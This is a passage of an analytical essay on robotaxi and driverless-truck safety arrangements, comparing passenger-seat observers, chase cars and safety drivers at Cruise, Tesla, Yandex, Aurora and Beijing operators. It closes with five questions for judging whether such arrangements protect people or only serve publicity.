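Under California's 2026 rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles can require a test driver or "support personnel" in the car, reduce the number of cars, or limit where and when they operate. It can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, and must lift the restriction once the company's data satisfy the department that the problem is fixed. "Support personnel" could mean someone with no controls at all, so an order should specify both who must be in the car and what controls they must have.

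Texas can also restrict a fleet, but only if its cars have caused serious bodily injury or are likely to. The state must first give the company time to correct the problem. If the company appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days, the restriction lapses. The public has been able to file complaints online since the rules became enforceable, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). However, the department considers action unlikely in less serious cases. In August 2026, a car drove through plastic bollards in Austin, which would probably not be serious enough for the state to restrict the fleet.

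### Cruise's return in Houston

Cruise returned to an earlier stage of testing than any of these tables would require. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld details, and the company took its cars off the road across the United States. In 2024 it resumed testing with safety drivers in Dallas, Houston and Phoenix. That October it moved some of the Houston drivers to the passenger seat.

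The order of the stages was sensible, and no Texas law required it. An observer in the passenger seat was also a suitable safeguard against the failure that had grounded the fleet, provided the observer's control stopped the car in its lane instead of pulling it over. Cruise did not disclose which of these the control did.

Cruise was less clear about when the stage would end. Mathews reported that General Motors expected to return to commercial driverless service "based on safety and other criteria" but had not decided when. GM did not specify the criteria in its statement. There was also financial pressure, as Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024 and GM was considering outside investors. Outsiders could not tell whether a later move to empty cars would reflect the cars' performance or the budget.

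### Tesla's removal of monitors in Austin

In some respects Tesla's sequence was cautious. It put monitors behind the wheel when it added motorways. In December 2025 it tested cars with nobody aboard while paying riders still had a monitor, according to InsideEVs, so its first empty trips did not put riders at risk. In January 2026 it removed the monitor from only a few cars, and chase vehicles followed those cars for about five days.

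The expansion was slow at first. Tesla announced in early June that its service without monitors covered the whole Austin metropolitan area, but a city presentation put its local fleet at only about 50 cars, as IT之家 reported. The cars drove about 380,000 miles without monitors in the six months to 22 July. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million by 3 September, so the fleet covered more miles in those six weeks than in the previous six months.

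The date the last monitor left Austin is unclear. None of the rides logged there over two weeks in August had one, but The Next Web reported that the tracking project had just corrected its sources. A week earlier, the project had listed only 28 active cars without monitors across six markets. After the correction, it listed nearly twice as many in Austin alone. Some of the sudden change therefore came from better counting, and Tesla may have removed the monitors more gradually than the project's data suggest.

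Tesla does badly on the conditions that an outsider can check. It published no criteria for removing the monitors, but Electrek noted that Elon Musk promised repeatedly between September and December 2025 that they would be gone by the end of the year. The first rides without monitors came three weeks after that deadline. The engineers may have waited until the cars were ready, or they may have rushed to meet the deadline. Tesla's stop logs and replays could settle this, but it has published neither.

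Tesla could have learned a great deal from its monitored miles about missed obstacles, stuck cars and poor remote help, but not much about deaths or serious injuries. By mid-January its cars had driven about 800,000 paid miles, by Fortune's count. Any type of failure that had never happened in that distance probably occurs less than once every 270,000 miles. Software changes during that period would have weakened even this evidence.

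The Cybercab makes the next decision harder to reverse. Tesla had more than 200 cars running without monitors in six cities when the Cybercab joined the Austin service in September 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. Adding a new model to a driverless permit would require a new application in California, while a company that already has an authorisation in Texas can add cars to its list. If a Model Y fleet develops a fault that requires a person to steer, Tesla can put safety drivers back the same day. It would first have to fit a Cybercab with a steering wheel and pedals, so it should keep enough Cybercabs with these controls, and enough trained drivers, to test a fix before the rest of the fleet returns to the road.

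## Judging whether the arrangement protects people or only looks like progress

A passenger-seat observer with a working stop button protects people less well than a safety driver but better than no observer at all. Critics tend to compare observers with safety drivers, while companies tend to compare them with having nobody in that role, so the two sides can agree on what an observer can do and still disagree about whether the arrangement is for show.

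### The case that it is for show

In 2025, Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, accused Tesla of moving its employees to the passenger seat only for optics. He made the accusation after an employee in Austin had to get out in traffic to reach the steering wheel. He argued that the move reduced safety because a person at the wheel has more ways to correct the car than a person with a stop button. He pointed to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla ran what he considered virtually the same system with an employee in the driver's seat because California required one there.

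The Bay Area comparison is the best part of this argument because it shows that Tesla could find people to sit at the wheel and was willing to run a service with them. Lambert is a little too absolute, since an observer in the passenger seat sees the right-hand kerb better than a driver does, but the better view hardly makes up for being unable to steer.

Philip Koopman made a more general argument on Safe Autonomy in May 2022, after a Cruise robotaxi had delayed a fire engine. He called removing the safety driver "pure theater" for the public and, he assumed, for investors. A company can keep testing with a driver in the seat. If the driver never has to act, the company has the same evidence about the car and has lost only the driver's wages. Any time the driver does have to act shows that the car wasn't ready to run without one.

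Koopman was writing about cars with no driver to take over, and his argument is stronger against an observer. An empty car saves a wage, but an observer has to be paid like a safety driver and takes up a seat a rider could have used. A chase vehicle requires a second car as well as a paid person. Saving money can't explain either arrangement, which leaves learning, legal requirements and publicity as possible reasons.

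Companies often reply that self-driving cars will prevent many deaths, so delaying them would also do harm. Ammann (2020), in *Cruise To Be 1st To Send Self-Driving Cars Onto San Francisco Streets*, promised that they would save millions of lives. Koopman rejects trading real harm now against theoretical benefits later, especially when the company could avoid the harm. The companies' argument also depends on whether moving the safety driver out of the driver's seat speeds up development. If it doesn't, the move saves no future lives to weigh against the harm.

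A third objection is that a car with a stop-button employee still has a safety driver in effect. Hawkins made the point gently in 2020, remarking that Cruise's cars were "not completely alone in the wilderness". The objection is mainly about what can be learned from the test miles. If the observer can prevent crashes, the observer deserves part of the credit for a clean record, and nobody knows how the car would have done alone. But riders don't get much protection from an observer who can't prevent crashes. A company that wants to claim both that its observer is useful and that its car doesn't need one has to publish the observer's stops.

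### What the companies say in reply

Aleksandr Anikin, who runs Yandex's self-driving service, complained in April 2026 that test drivers have to take over at the slightest threat. Yandex's management likens this to overprotection and wants the driver to intervene only at a critical moment, according to www1.ru's *Robotaxis Will Be Allowed to Violate Traffic Rules* (2026).

A safety driver who brakes whenever the car gets close to a parked van never finds out whether the car would have moved over by itself. After thousands of such corrections, the engineers know less than they should about how the car drives. An observer with only a stop button can't make small corrections, and each stop shows clearly in the log.

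But a company could also tell its safety drivers to wait before intervening. In the 35 mph example, a safety driver stops the car in 18 metres less than an observer using a stop command. The driver could therefore wait more than a second longer and still stop in the same place, giving the car more time to correct its own mistakes. However, few people with their hands beside a steering wheel will wait that long. I expect waiting to work best on slow, quiet streets, where a late stop is usually good enough.

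**Learning to run without a driver.** Motional, which calls its observers Safety Stewards, described this as a role its staff had to learn. In an update for Boston, Motional (2021) wrote that it was refining the protocols, including when and how stewards use the emergency stop buttons. This preparation is sensible, but it trains people for a job that ends when the observers are removed, whereas what riders and remote staff learn is more likely to remain useful.

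Yandex's service in Innopolis averaged about 20 trips a day, each about ten minutes long, with a safety engineer in the passenger seat. One student told Yandex that the first ride was a little nerve-wracking, but that after about ten it felt like a normal taxi. Yandex picked the quotation, so it is thin evidence that riders adjust, but unease about driverless cars is common. In a February Pew survey cited by The Texas Tribune (2026), seven in ten US adults were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in one. An observer lets such people get used to an empty driver's seat before they have to ride alone.

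Some of Tesla's critics have supplied evidence that passenger-seat observers are better than nobody. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, reported the view of Elias Martinez, who hosts a community tracker of Tesla's driving software, that the Austin cars were nowhere near safe enough to lose their monitors. The article's example was the near miss with a train. If Martinez is right, the observers were doing something useful.

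Whether Tesla deserves credit for the observers depends on what they are compared with. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors to expect a June launch with "no one in the car", according to Mathews (2025). The observers were a safety improvement on that plan, but a step down from the safety drivers in Tesla's Bay Area service. The comparison with the Bay Area seems fairer when a company has safety drivers available, because otherwise it could earn credit for any precaution by first announcing something more dangerous.

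A halfway stage may also tempt a company to remove the safety driver early. A developer that would not dare to run an empty car may be comfortable running one with an observer. Months with an observer then replace months with a safety driver, so it no longer helps that an observer is better than nobody.

The best support for the companies is an 18-month outside review of Motional's designs, test results and training by the certification body TÜV SÜD. It endorsed driverless testing within approved conditions with a steward in the passenger seat, so it assessed the car and the observer together. Motional said its stewards had not yet needed to stop a car in driverless operation. This is encouraging about the car, but it also means the stewards had not had to respond to a real emergency.

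A new stage brings faults that nobody predicted, and the frequent ones tend to appear first, so a brief overlap, with someone close by for the first days or weeks, limits the damage. Yandex described its whole programme this way in October 2023. According to TASS's *Yandex starts testing self-driving cars without driver in cabin*, the test driver first sat at the wheel, then in the passenger seat with an emergency braking device. In the last stage, the car was empty and an operator in a chase vehicle could stop it remotely. Nuro, TuSimple and Tesla are also known to have used chase vehicles.

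Keeping someone nearby after removing the safety driver limits the immediate danger only if that person can stop the car. Yandex told the public that its chase crew could, but Tesla has not said this of its own. This is a better objection to Tesla's chase cars than Electrek's, which was that a truly ready system would not need them. Electrek's objection would apply equally to any safety driver, and no engineer can be certain that a car is ready before it has driven alone.

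Yandex has defended its passenger-seat service on grounds of both appearance and safety. In Realnoe Vremya's *It is absolutely guaranteed that unmanned taxi will be cheaper*, Dmitry Polischuk, the head of Yandex's self-driving project, called the service a "more authentic format" than rival services with someone at the wheel. He then said that conditions in Innopolis made it possible there. Only the second reason is useful to a regulator, and it applies only to similar streets. In April 2026, more than two years after the "final stage" began in Innopolis, Yandex was still complaining about having to use test drivers.

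### The announcement of 22 January 2026

Musk posted that Tesla had started robotaxi drives in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". In the rest of the post, he congratulated Tesla's AI team and invited engineers to apply for jobs. The post included a rider's video, which Gizmodo (2026) describes as filmed from the back seat, with nobody at the wheel. A forward-facing camera there would not have shown a car following behind.

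The post did not mention the chase cars, which became known through Joe Tegtmeyer's video. Hurd concluded that Musk had been "quite literal" and noted that few outlets had reported the chase cars. TTNews, for example, covered the announcement without mentioning them.

Tesla's shares hit their high for the session after the post and were up as much as 4% by 2.30 pm in New York. Uber and Lyft shares fell by more than 3%, then recovered some of the loss. Electrek reported that most of Tesla's rise came after Musk shared the news.

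Those movements suggest investors saw the announcement as important and bad for competitors. They also show how much a company can gain from this kind of milestone, and Tesla had particular reason to want one because it had just reported a second consecutive annual fall in vehicle sales. They don't show how the shares would have moved if Musk had mentioned the chase cars, or that he left them out to raise the price.

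Electrek fairly called the wording technically true but misleading. The post was accurate for a rider about who would be in the car, but an investor wanted to know whether Tesla was ready to let the cars drive alone, and on that day it apparently wasn't. The post would not have been misleading with one more sentence saying that a staffed car followed each robotaxi and whether the crew could stop the robotaxi.

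On the earnings call six days later, Musk said the company was being "paranoid about safety", according to Gizmodo, and described the rollout as very cautious, according to MarketBeat. He mentioned the chase cars only to say that they were gone, though Tesla could have presented them as a point in its favour.

The announcement also made the new service sound easier to find than it was. By the night of 28 January, a Tesla enthusiast, David Moss, had taken 54 robotaxi rides looking for a car without a monitor and hadn't found one. If those rides were a random sample, fewer than about 6% of rides lacked a monitor. That fits the statement by Tesla's head of AI that there were only "a few" such cars, and it doesn't contradict Musk's claim that Tesla chose the paid rides at random. Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was reserving the unmonitored cars for loyal influencers. Moss's rides don't show whether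 this was true, because he may have kept hailing cars where or when the few unmonitored ones weren't running.

### Aurora puts an observer back at the wheel

Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, launched a commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with an observer riding in the back of the cab on some trips. Less than three weeks later, it moved the observer to the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025).

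In the post *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for a person in the driver's seat because its vehicle contained certain prototype parts. Aurora agreed out of respect for its partner, but was confident that safety did not require a person there.

Urmson cited nearly 10,000 requirements, 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. The miles add little evidence of safety, because even if they included no serious failures, they would only rule out a rate higher than about one every 2,000 miles. Aurora's confidence therefore has to rest on the tests, and an outsider would want to know how many of them covered the parts that worried PACCAR.

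The observer's role is also unclear. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, and that Aurora's system would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. These accounts could both be true if the observer could reach the wheel and pedals but had instructions not to use them.

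The observer's instructions determine whether the observer protects anyone. If the observer was supposed to brake when a prototype part failed, Aurora still had a safety driver, with a different title. If the observer was supposed to sit still, PACCAR gained very little from its request. A regulator assessing such an arrangement should ask for the written instructions and check whether the observer has trained to take over.

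The case doesn't fully support either side of the argument about theatre. The change embarrassed Aurora, and Axios called it another speed bump after a widely watched milestone, so a company interested only in appearances would have resisted it. But Urmson insisted that the observer would not drive, which let Aurora keep describing its system as fully responsible for the trip. Aurora's use of the seat depended on a supplier's wishes, and nothing in the critics' explanation or the companies' usual replies would have led anyone to expect that.

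### Five questions to ask

A reader who comes across a new arrangement of this kind can judge it fairly quickly:

1. **What is the comparison?** Find out whether the company had safety drivers available, and whether the law allowed an empty car. If it could have used a safety driver, compare the arrangement with that.
2. **Which emergencies does the person change?** Name a specific one, such as a cyclist approaching head-on, and say what the person would do. "Monitoring safety" is not an answer.
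3. **Is the control documented?** The company should say what the control does, whether it depends on the driving software and how long it takes to act.
4. **Is the arrangement disclosed?** It should be in the announcement that claims the progress. A reply to a reporter who asked is worth less, and a rider's video is not disclosure by the company.
5. **What ends it?** Look for conditions that the car has to meet. A date is a plan, and "eventually" is not even that.

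The second and third questions are about protection, and the last two are mostly about honesty. I would judge protection and honesty separately, because a company can describe a useless precaution honestly or make misleading claims about a good one.

| Question | Cruise, 2020 | Beijing, 2022 | Tesla, June 2025 | Tesla, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Safety driver; the permit also allowed an empty car | Safety driver; the permit did not allow an empty car | Safety driver, as in the Bay Area | Monitor in the car |
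| Emergencies changed | Obstacles ahead, at up to 30 mph | Depends on the control | Some slow hazards and a railway crossing | Perhaps only what happens after a stop |
| Control documented | That it stops the car, but not how | Only in general test rules | Partly | No |
| Disclosed | Yes | Yes, as a permit condition | Yes, riders could see the observer | Only once it had ended |
| What ends it | "Eventually" | The next permit stage | A deadline | Ended within days, without a stated reason |

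### Cruise in 2020

Cruise was reasonably open about having an employee in the car. In October 2020 Ammann called safely removing the driver the "true benchmark" of a self-driving car and told San Franciscans they might see cars with no one inside. When the tests began in December, an employee was in the car, but Cruise showed that person in its own video and a spokesperson explained what they could and couldn't do.

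Cruise was under some pressure to show progress, because it had missed its 2019 target for a commercial service and Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix that October. It still limited the risk to riders by carrying only employees. It ran five cars at no more than 30 mph, so a stop switch was a plausible safeguard against an obstacle ahead.

Koopman's objection still applies, because Cruise could have learned most of the same things about the driving with someone at the wheel. Cruise also gave no conditions for removing the observer. I would call this a limited safeguard that the company described honestly but introduced before explaining why it needed to.

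### Beijing in 2022

Beijing's arrangement is the hardest to dismiss as show because the permits required a supervisor in the passenger seat, and the Associated Press (2022) included that requirement in its report on them. Baidu (2022) still promoted them enthusiastically, as China's first "driverless" permits for public ride-hailing and a major step towards a fully driverless future.

The city had also announced its next steps in a three-stage plan that moved the operator from seat to seat and then out of the car, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Tests with nobody aboard began in a 20-square-kilometre area, with staff watching remotely. Beijing E-Town (2023) reported that by April 2023, about a year after the first permits, the public could hail cars with no safety driver aboard in a 60-square-kilometre area, with ten cars from each company.

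A published sequence of stages makes it harder for a company to keep observers indefinitely while calling its service driverless, or to remove them to meet its own deadline. It doesn't show that the cars were ready. The last stage had strict technical requirements, but outsiders can't tell how strict without published figures. Until someone also documents what controls the supervisors had within reach, Beijing deserves more credit for being honest about the arrangement than for protecting people with it.

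### Tesla in 2025 and 2026

The observers in Tesla's first Austin cars protected people. They stopped one car behind a reversing truck and another before a railway crossing. Without an observer, either car might have hit something. Riders could see the observers and film some of their controls, which were on the screen.

The arrangement compares badly with using safety drivers, which Tesla was free to do in Austin from the start. It began using them in the Bay Area that summer, and put them behind the wheel in Austin when it added motorways. Tesla has given no safety reason for starting with observers in the passenger seat. The corrections argument might be one, but Tesla would have to show that it used the observers' stops as evidence, and it has published nothing that shows this. Publicity is the most likely explanation for seating the observers there, although they were useful.

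The case that the chase cars of January 2026 protected people is weaker. No control that let their crews stop the robotaxi has been documented, so nobody outside Tesla can name an emergency whose outcome the crews would have changed before the robotaxi came to rest. The chase cars may have been useful for validation. Hurd expected them to stay for as long as the software had limits, but they were gone within a week, and Tesla did not say what the crews had found or what result had satisfied the company.

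Tesla could easily have answered the questions about control and disclosure. When Yandex introduced its chase cars in Innopolis, it said in one sentence that an operator was following and could stop the car remotely. A regulator would still have to test that claim on a track, but would know what to test.
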